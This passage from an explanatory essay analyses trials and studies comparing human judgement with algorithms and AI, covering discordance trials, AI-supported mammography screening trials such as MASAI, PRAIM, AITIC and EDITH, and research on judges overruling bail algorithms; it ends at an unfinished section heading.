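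The example is based on FOAM, a discordance trial described in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021). Its planned enrolment was only 1,163 women. At a disagreement rate of 8.4%, about 98 of them would have had conflicting results, which is far too few to detect a 10-point difference reliably. FOAM had the easier aim of showing that the foam test was not much worse.

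### Diabetes in pregnancy

The GEMS trial in New Zealand shows how an effect can be hard to detect when two methods usually agree. It randomly assigned 4,061 pregnant women to a lower or a higher blood sugar threshold for diagnosing gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that appears in pregnancy (Crowther, 2022). The condition can make babies grow too large, which complicates birth. Doctors diagnosed and treated 15.3% of women in the lower-threshold arm and 6.1% in the higher-threshold arm.

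The share of babies who were large for their gestational age was 8.8% with the lower threshold and 8.9% with the higher one, and the researchers concluded that the lower threshold did not reduce the risk. But most women would have had the same diagnosis under either threshold. Only 373 women (9.2%) had results between the two, so their treatment depended on which trial arm they were in. The researchers had planned in advance to analyse these women separately. The table shows their results, and the row for the remaining women was calculated by subtracting these 373 from the totals.

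| Babies large for gestational age | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's result between the thresholds | 12 of 195 (6.2%) | 32 of 178 (18.0%) |
| All other mothers | 166 of 1,824 (9.1%) | 149 of 1,853 (8.0%) |
| Everyone | 178 of 2,019 (8.8%) | 181 of 2,031 (8.9%) |

Among the women in the first row, treatment cut the risk of having a large baby by about two-thirds (adjusted relative risk 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.62). Their risk fell by 11.8 percentage points, and they made up 9.2% of all the women, so the overall rate should have fallen by 1.1 points. But among the other women, whose care was the same in both arms, large babies were 1.1 points more common in the lower-threshold arm. That difference is well within the range of chance, and it almost exactly cancelled the benefit in the overall rate.

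The overall result is consistent with the subgroup result. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in risk to a 19% increase, and a fall of 1.1 points would be a reduction of about 12%, which is within that range. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of 2.9 points, but given the numbers they observed, the overall rate would have fallen by only 1.7 points even if treatment had prevented every large baby in the disputed group.

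Several doctors made this criticism in letters to the journal. Painter, van Rijn and Bossuyt (2022) called for trials aimed at women between the thresholds. Bossuyt had helped to propose the discordance design 22 years earlier. Smith and Sovio calculated that GEMS had less than a 20% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction across all women, but about a 70% chance of detecting a halving of risk within the disputed group. In their reply, Crowther and a co-author agreed that the 91% of women whose care was unaffected had dominated the overall result and that the disputed group needed more trials, but they defended reporting both results.

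If the subgroup effect is accurate, a two-arm trial would need more than 21,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting it in the overall rate. A discordance trial would need about 240 disputed cases, from roughly 2,600 women. The effect may be an overestimate, since only 44 large babies were born in the disputed group. The benefit per woman treated is also uncertain, since the published adjusted estimate is one large baby prevented for every four women (confidence interval two to 17), while the raw percentages give one for every eight or nine.

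The downsides of treatment were also clearer in the disputed group. Doctors induced labour in 57% of the treated women and 30% of the untreated women. Among the treated women's babies, 27% needed treatment for low blood sugar, compared with 9% of the untreated women's babies, though some of the latter may have had low blood sugar that nobody looked for. But pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in the mother's blood pressure, affected only one treated woman and ten untreated women.

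### Chemotherapy for breast cancer

MINDACT, a trial in women with early breast cancer, randomised only the disagreements. EORTC's *Long term results from MINDACT trial confirm importance of gene expression signature* (2021) reports that doctors made two estimates of the risk that each woman's cancer would spread, one from ordinary clinical features and one from the activity of 70 genes in the tumour. Women at high risk by both estimates had chemotherapy, and women at low risk by both did not. Women whose estimates disagreed were randomly assigned to treatment based on one or the other.

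The disagreement that mattered most was high clinical risk with low genetic risk, because in those cases the gene test could spare women chemotherapy. Of the women in this group who did not have chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive and free of distant spread after five years. The trial was designed to show that this figure was at least 92%, according to *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer*.

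This main analysis did not use the randomised comparison. It showed that women in the group do well without chemotherapy, but not whether they would do better with it. The same article reports that the advantage of chemotherapy was about 1.5 percentage points after five years, but that the trial was too small to settle the question. It weighs this advantage against the risks of severe heart failure, in about 0.5% of patients, and acute leukaemia, in another 0.5%. After eight years the gap was 2.6 percentage points (92.0% with chemotherapy, 89.4% without), and MDedge's *Early breast cancer* (2021) reports no benefit in women over 50.

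The trial was too small to answer this question. The group had 1,550 patients, and detecting a difference of 1.5 points with the usual 80% power would take about 6,000. Randomising only the disagreements removes the noise from cases where the human and the AI agree, but detecting a small effect among the disputed cases still takes many of them.

The results for women with the opposite disagreement, low clinical risk but high genetic risk, were even less informative. *Recommendations from the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer for multigene testing* gives chemotherapy a hazard ratio of 0.90 for distant spread or death, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 2.01, so chemotherapy might have more than halved their risk or doubled it.

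### Could a screening programme do this?

None of the screening studies described so far randomised disputed mammograms. Panels, arbitrators or fixed rules settled the disagreements, and it is unclear whether any screening programme has ever settled them at random.

The London results can be used to estimate the size of such a trial. Panels dismissed AI flags for 2,400 women (5.3%), of whom 28 (1.2%) had interval cancers. If recalling these women would halve that rate, a trial that recalled a random half of the women with dismissed flags would need about 8,000 of them, from roughly 150,000 women screened. A two-arm trial of the same policy would need around 900,000, more than the 660,000 planned for EDITH. The reduction is about sixfold, less than the 19-fold that the 1/f rule predicts, because interval cancers are unusually common among the disputed cases, which makes their outcomes more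 variable.

The trial would also cause harm, because at least 3,800 of the 4,000 women recalled would probably have no cancer to find. Across 150,000 women, the extra recalls would raise the recall rate by 2.6 percentage points, more than half the usual English rate. Raising the AI's threshold, or randomising only its most confident flags, would reduce the number of extra recalls.

A more basic objection is that it seems wrong to choose at random which warnings of cancer to ignore. Rodger and colleagues state the usual condition for such a trial, which is genuine uncertainty about which option is better. GEMS met it because official bodies recommended different thresholds, so women in both arms received care that some guideline endorsed. For mammograms, whether a trial is acceptable depends on who raised the flag. When a panel dismisses an AI's flag, the woman normally goes home, so a trial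 that recalls some of these women at random gives nobody less than ordinary care.

Ignoring human flags is harder to justify. In Stockholm, panels recalled 360 women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and nine had cancer. A trial that recalled only a random half of these women would have sent four or five home with a cancer that the hospital could have found. A programme could limit the trial to cases that the readers found only faintly suspicious, or offer an early repeat mammogram in place of a recall. It could also randomise only the AI's flags, but the result would not apply to women whom only the readers had flagged. Hot and colleagues point out that the best policy may differ between the two kinds of disagreement. For example, it may be wise to follow a new test when it contradicts a positive result but not when it contradicts a negative one.

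Staff may also behave differently if they know a case is disputed. Rodger and colleagues warn that this knowledge could discourage patients and doctors from joining the trial, and could affect treatment after randomisation. For example, a clinic that knows a panel saw nothing suspicious might examine the woman less thoroughly. Hot and colleagues describe a design called random disclosure, which avoids this problem. Everyone has both tests, but staff see only one result, chosen at random, so they can't tell whether the other one differed. Similarly, every woman in GEMS took the same glucose test, and she and her carers learned only whether she had diabetes by the threshold she had been assigned.

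Screening software could easily run such a trial by choosing at random, before anyone reads the mammogram, whose decision will count, and sending the clinic only that decision. The AI can process every image at little cost, so researchers could later identify the disagreements even in a trial that looked like an ordinary two-arm one. But the programme would hold warnings about some women that neither they nor their doctors could see, and women would have to agree to that beforehand.

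A discordance trial doesn't measure joint misses, because the researchers don't need to follow people on whom the tests agree. This is harmless for deciding which judge to trust, but the trial would exclude the 2,464 women in the English data whose cancers neither reader flagged. Elzner and colleagues suggest tracking agreed cases through registries, and many screening programmes already have suitable cancer registries.

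Rodger and colleagues also object that people with conflicting results may differ from everyone else, so the findings may not generalise. This matters little when choosing between the two tests, because the choice affects only the disputed cases. But the findings do depend on which pair of judges is compared. When Kelly and colleagues moved their AI from old images to new ones, it flagged so many more women than expected that they had to change its threshold. Any such change alters which cases are disputed, so a D measured before the change may not hold afterwards.

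The design also requires both judges to assess every case. It can measure whose decision is better when they conflict, but not how much reading time a programme would save by dropping one judge, or whether the other would become more careful or less so.

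## Randomised trials of whole reading workflows

Two-arm trials of whole reading workflows have to be very large, but they can measure what a discordance trial leaves out, such as the time a programme saves by dropping a reader. If the two workflows differ in three ways, the trial measures only the combined effect of all three.

### One reader with computer marks

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for a person to check. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) reports CADET II, a trial at three English centres that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers.

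CADET II randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. The first two groups had only 12 and 8 cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the women whose mammograms were read both ways, which makes the trial mostly a paired study. Among these women, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. Double reading led to the recall of 3.4% of the women, and the single reader with CAD recalled 3.9%.

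The two processes found similar numbers of cancers but disagreed on a good many of them. If the 227 are all the cancers that either process found, 170 were found by both processes, 29 only by double reading, and 28 only by the single reader with CAD. Each process would then have missed about one in eight of the 227.

CADET II compared reading by two people with reading by one person who had computer marks. Arbitration may also have differed between the arms. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should add arbitration to keep recalls down, so some of the extra recalls with CAD may be due to less arbitration rather than to the marks.

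CAD did not last as a substitute for the second reader. A 2007 American study led by Joshua Fenton had already found that it increased false positives without significantly improving sensitivity. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) conclude from the later evidence that its use in screening could not be justified.

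The two results are hard to reconcile. If CAD added nothing to one reader, and one reader with CAD matched two readers, then a second reader would add nothing either. The routine records contradict this. Fenton's study may have missed a gain in sensitivity, or CAD may have helped only readers who considered each mark carefully, as readers in a trial perhaps do.

### MASAI

MASAI was the first randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southern Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading, in which the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. For the other half, an AI called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. The table shows this procedure and the results Lång and colleagues report for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

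| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks shown | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

(The AI could not score another 306 women, who had standard double reading.)

Radiologists could always see the score. If a mammogram had marks, they first read it without the marks. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they knew which workflow they were using.

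*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection, recall and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
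| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported workflow found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). This is a strong result for the workflow as a whole.

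The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is less certain. The non-inferiority margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, which narrowly meets the margin. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit above 20%.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the trial doesn't establish that there was any reduction. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). A gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

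Rare outcomes make narrow margins hard to test. If the two workflows had been exactly equal, a trial with this many interval cancers would have had about a one-in-four chance of meeting the 20% margin. Raising that chance to four in five would require about half a million women.

### Several changes at once

The AI group's workflow differed from double reading in at least four ways:

- One radiologist, instead of two, read about nine in ten mammograms.
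- The radiologists knew the AI's score.
- They saw its marks on the higher-scoring mammograms.
- They had instructions to recall nearly all of the riskiest 1%.

The trial doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed to its result. The net gain of 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women could have arisen if the scores, marks and instructions added 2.0 and dropping the second reader lost 0.6. It could also have arisen if the AI's help added 1.4 and the second reader had been contributing nothing. Only the first case would be a reason to bring the second reader back while keeping the AI's help.

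A trial with four groups could separate the two effects by testing single and double reading, each with and without AI. The difference between the two groups with AI would measure what a second reader adds to an AI-supported workflow. But even that trial, like MASAI, would not measure what the first reader adds, because at least one radiologist would still read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that for this reason MASAI does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

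The remaining radiologist was also not an independent check on the AI, because Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected that a radiologist who knew a mammogram was low-risk would flag fewer harmless shadows, and that one who knew it was high-risk would miss fewer cancers. This deliberately uses the prevalence effect described earlier. False alarms did not rise, and Lång and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence did no harm, but harmful deference could also lead radiologists to miss cancers in the low-risk group. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe. The human contribution could then shrink even if the official procedure stayed the same. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI-supported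 screening.

### Why finding more cancers isn't enough

The AI-supported workflow found 76 more cancers at screening than double reading did, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Over the two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Randomisation should have given the groups about the same number of women with cancer, and chance would produce a gap of 65 or more only about 2% of the time.

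Two other possible explanations are that the workflow found some cancers that double reading would have found at the next screen, and that it overdiagnosed others. Both add to the detection rate in the same way.

Sensitivity doesn't settle the matter either, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not the cancer is harmful. If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. The AI group's actual sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group's, and the extra detections alone account for 4.6 of those points.

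The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that screening found 270 invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 in the control group, and that the additional ones were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The relative increase was larger for cancers confined to the milk ducts, with 68 in the AI group and 45 in the control group, but about half of the additional ones were high-grade and none were in the lowest grade. As with the cancers that only second readers flagged, this pattern fits early detection but doesn't rule out some overdiagnosis.

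Researchers are cautious because of the results from earlier technologies. Lång and colleagues report that Fenton's work on computer-aided detection (CAD) found 34% more cancers confined to the ducts, but no matching rise in invasive cancers. The 34% rise could have been due to chance. Tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images taken from several angles, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

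Interval cancers are a better test because overdiagnosis can't lower their number. However, they are rare, and most would still occur even with a perfect reader.

If the AI found cancers early, the next round of screening should find fewer in the AI group, and the totals in the two groups should move closer together. If the totals stay apart for many years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation. Lång and colleagues also point out that a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers when a programme first uses it, so the 29% gain may shrink in later rounds. Both groups would need the same kind of reading at the next screen, because otherwise a difference in that round could come from the new reading rather than from what the first one left undetected.

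### A larger comparison without randomisation

PRAIM, the German study cited earlier for its figures on AI warnings, is more than four times the size of MASAI. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI, 17.6% higher than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Consultant360 gives recall rates of 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

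In PRAIM, two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so the study compares two readers who have an AI available with two who don't. This measures what AI adds to human readers. PRAIM doesn't test single reading, which was the main change in MASAI.

For each mammogram, the radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Inside Precision Medicine explains that the software analysed every mammogram but showed its results only in a special viewer. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists read it and submitted the report in that viewer. The other radiologist may never have seen the AI's result.

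This creates a selection problem. The software had tagged about 60% of mammograms as normal, and some radiologists preferred to use the viewer for those and read more complex cases in their usual software, partly because it had features such as synchronised zoom. An excess of easy, healthy cases in the AI group would lower its detection rate and make the AI look worse than it was. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could correct only for differences they had recorded. A radiologist might, for instance, have switched viewers after noticing something odd on the image, and might not have recorded why.

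A very large study can still have this bias, because its narrow confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty due to chance. But PRAIM and MASAI both found more cancers with AI and little change in false alarms, using different workflows and different AIs, so selection probably doesn't explain all of PRAIM's result.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

A Spanish trial called AITIC went further than MASAI by testing a workflow in which nobody reads the low-risk mammograms. The AI passed those as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024 and compared this workflow with ordinary double reading. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) gives the results.

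| | AI workflow | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Radiologists' workload | 63.6% lower | – |

The AI workflow found one more cancer and caused seven more recalls per 1,000 women, or about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. That is well below the 18 to 35 that Dutch readers seem to accept. Both increases came from ordinary mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 and recall by 13 per 1,000. Neither rate changed much for women screened with tomosynthesis.

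According to Diagnostic Imaging, AITIC was a paired trial, so each mammogram went through both the AI workflow and ordinary double reading, which meant that radiologists still read the low-risk mammograms. The trial therefore shows what the workflow would have found, but not how women would fare in a programme where nobody looks at most of the images.

The trial also changed two things at once. It left the low-risk mammograms unread, which can only lose cancers, and gave radiologists AI support on the remaining third, which may help them find more. The extra cancer per 1,000 is the sum of a loss and a larger gain, so it does not show that reading the low-risk mammograms is worthless.

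Other studies help to estimate the loss. MASAI used the same version of Transpara, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the same low-risk cut-off for AITIC's plan as MASAI used, a score of 7. Among MASAI's first 39,996 women, six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found (2.5%) were in the low-risk group. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used the records of 99,489 Norwegian women to simulate passing everyone who scored 7 or less. This would have cut reading by 70.8% and missed 21 of 688 cancers found at screening (3.1%). A stricter cut-off of 5 would have cut reading by 55.4% and missed 15. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes another Norwegian simulation, for tomosynthesis, in which triage would have avoided about 70% of readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

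A person who reads the low-risk mammograms therefore seems to find about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened. In MASAI, finding each of these cancers took about 5,000 readings, or 100 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. England's second readers needed about 1,300 readings to find one cancer that the first reader had missed.

MASAI's estimate could be too high or too low. Radiologists who knew the score was low may have searched less carefully and missed cancers. About a quarter of recalls among women scoring 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Some of the six cancers may have been found because of these symptoms, which a programme could still ask about if nobody read the image.

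### EDITH

The British EDITH trial will be much larger than MASAI. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registration, describes three arms with about 220,000 women each:

| Arm | First reading | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two people | Arbitration of disagreements |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI | Arbitration of disagreements |
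| AI triage | The AI, then one person if the risk is low or two if it is high | Arbitration of disagreements and of all very high AI scores |

The researchers will randomise clinic days, so that all women who attend a centre on the same day are in the same arm. Presumably this lets readers work through a whole batch under one procedure. Each centre will use one AI tool, chosen at random from those approved for the trial. If the AI can't read a woman's images, two humans will read them, but she will still count in her assigned arm. The results will therefore show how each policy performs for all women, including those whose images the AI can't read.

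Comparing the second arm with the control arm nearly isolates the effect of replacing one human reader with an AI, although the arbitrators will see a different mix of cases. The triage arm changes several things at once, as MASAI did. The government announcement, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, describes the aim as having one specialist do a job that now takes two.

Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The registration had planned for it to start about six months earlier. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says the trial will run for the next three years. The first main analysis will cover only detection and recall. Results on interval cancers and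 the next screening round require more than three years of follow-up, so they can't be complete before the end of 2031 even if recruitment finishes on the registered date.

### How much worse is acceptable?

In EDITH's registration, the researchers set the smallest worthwhile gain at one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, a figure they took from MASAI's interim results. They set a non-inferiority margin of two extra recalls per 1,000 women after consulting researchers and representatives of patients and the public.

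A workflow that only just met both standards would recall two extra women for each extra cancer it found, one with cancer and one as a false alarm. A workflow that found one more cancer and recalled ten more women per 1,000 would fail EDITH's recall standard, even though it would be clearly worthwhile by Dutch readers' standards. The table applies the two standards to the earlier studies.

| | Extra cancers per 1,000 | Extra recalls per 1,000 |
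|---|---|---|
| EDITH's standards | At least 1 | At most 2 |
| CADET II | 0 | 5 |
| MASAI | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| PRAIM | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| AITIC | 1.0 | 7 |

AITIC's workflow reaches the detection target but causes more than three times the permitted number of extra recalls. Whether it is a success depends on how one values those recalls. There may be good reasons for a strict limit, such as a shortage of clinic appointments, but they depend on resources and priorities and can't be derived from screening data.

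MASAI's margin reflects a different trade-off, between reading workload and interval cancers, which its researchers say they weighed when they chose 20%. In a group the size of theirs, that margin allows about 19 more interval cancers. The AI workflow saved about 48,000 readings, so the margin allows up to one more interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, which is about 52 hours of a radiologist's time. The observed result was much better, with no sign of more interval cancers, but a result near the limit would also have counted as "non-inferior".

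MASAI's interim safety check was more permissive still. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000, compared with the programme's usual 5. In the interim report, "safe" therefore partly means that detection stayed above a minimum that allowed the loss of two in every five of the cancers usually detected. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000, so the low minimum did not affect the conclusion.

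The wording of a hypothesis can matter as much as the number in it. EDITH's registration defines its null hypothesis as a difference in detection of less than 1 per 1,000. Taken literally, this means that an AI arm must show a gain that is confidently above 1. With 220,000 women per arm and England's usual detection rate, the margin of error would be about 0.6, so the observed gain would have to be about 1.6. If the researchers instead test for any gain at all, as is more common, an observed gain of 0.6 would be enough. For recalls, the observed increase would have to be below about 0.8 per 1,000 to rule out an increase of more than 2. (These figures ignore the clustering by clinic day, which would widen the margins somewhat.)

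None of these standards applies to a workflow without people, because at least one person reads each mammogram in every arm of EDITH, CADET II and MASAI. ScreenTrustCAD's AI found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, but radiologists still decided whom to recall. One reason to keep a person in the process, according to Lång and colleagues, is that the law and ethics of using an AI as the only reader are unsettled.

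Even a trial limited to low-risk mammograms would need about 860,000 women, randomised to one reading or none, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference in interval cancers. This assumes that one low-risk woman in 1,000 has an interval cancer when a radiologist reads her mammogram, and that without a reading, the 0.2 cancers per 1,000 that radiologists found in MASAI's low-risk group would all become interval cancers too. A paired study like AITIC needs far fewer women to count the cancers that only the human readers found. But if doctors act on those readers' flags, it can't show what would have happened to the women if no radiologist had read their mammograms.

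## What human overrides add outside medicine

The screening trials show little about what people add to an AI working alone. Researchers have come closer to measuring this in American courts, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. Most judges in one large city did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, but the judge in a Wisconsin county did better.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

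After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. In many courts, an algorithm first estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again, and recommends release or detention.

Researchers can check a decision to release a defendant by seeing what the person does afterward, but they can't check a decision to detain, because a person in jail has no opportunity to skip court. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe. It is a more severe form of the verification bias in old screening records, because nobody ever finds out what a detained defendant would have done.

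In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated how often defendants would commit misconduct if all of them were released, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, so the misconduct rate among the defendants they released is roughly what it would be if the whole group were released. Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, and 13.8% of those whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

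They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm also released 80%, choosing those with the lowest risk scores. This way, a judge doesn't look less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm.

The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. On average, these overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges (standard error 6 points) did worse than the algorithm, and 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Given the first standard error, the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anything from almost none to about a fifth.

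The published figures also allow a rough split of the overrides by direction:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 74% | 14% |
| Release | Detained | 10% | About 10% (estimated) |
| Detain | Released | 9% | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 7% | Too uncertain to estimate |

Defendants whom the judges released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct twice as often as the other released defendants. The judges also detained a similar number whom the algorithm would have released. The estimate of how many of these detainees would have committed misconduct if released is imprecise, with a plausible range from zero to about 23%. Even at 23%, they were lower-risk than the defendants released against advice.

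These results depend heavily on the extended lines. Without them, one could only assume the extremes, that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have offended, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the lines don't have to extend far, because some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

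How often a judge overruled the algorithm did not predict how well the judge did it, and neither did experience, political party or a law degree. The differences between judges were still real, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise). The only characteristic that predicted performance was a background in law enforcement, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

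The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm used age, criminal record and current charges, while the judge's report could also mention details such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

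Angelova and colleagues report that a 2018 hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overruled a screening test hired worse employees. Unlike in the bail study, the number of overrides was informative.

Agreement with an algorithm can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations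 change the personal consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm agreed.

### A trial that hid the score from the judge

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers calculated a bail recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores defendants on age and nine facts about their criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

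Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. They call a decision wrong if the judge releases someone on a signature bond who then offends, or requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second kind of error can't be observed directly, because nobody sees how a person required to post cash bail would have behaved without it (the selective labels problem). Randomisation still makes it possible to measure the difference in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with the algorithm.

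In an invented example, each arm has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750, of whom 600 behave well and 150 offend. With the score, the judge gives them to 760, of whom 620 behave well and 140 offend. Because assignment was random, both arms should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge released 20 more of them with the score, so 20 fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. The score therefore prevented ten wrong releases and 20 unnecessary bail orders, even though nobody knows the total number of unnecessary orders in either arm.

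In the actual trial, with 1,891 cases, the score produced no significant improvement. It did make the judge agree with the algorithm more often.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Only the algorithm chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
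| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The agreement rate rose by 5.6 points while the judge's error rate stayed the same. Anyone monitoring only the agreement rate might have concluded that the judge and the algorithm were working together better.

No arm of the trial left the decision to the algorithm, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even a range can be informative, as the table shows. In the arm without the score, following the algorithm would have spared cash bail for the 89 defendants in the last row. That would have prevented 89 unnecessary bail orders if all of them would have behaved well, and fewer otherwise. But the algorithm would also have required bail from 195 people whom the judge released, and the researchers know how those people behaved. Unless more than half of them offended, the algorithm would have imposed more unnecessary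 bail than the judge did. Across all cases, 18% of defendants missed a court date and 25% were accused of a new crime.

The full, more refined analysis also found that the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Whether that makes it worse than the judge depends on the weight given to each kind of error, as with false alarms and missed cancers. In the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the algorithm was clearly better than the judge. The judge was clearly better when an unnecessary bail order was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and it too was harsher than the judge.

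These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method.

### Why the two bail studies disagree

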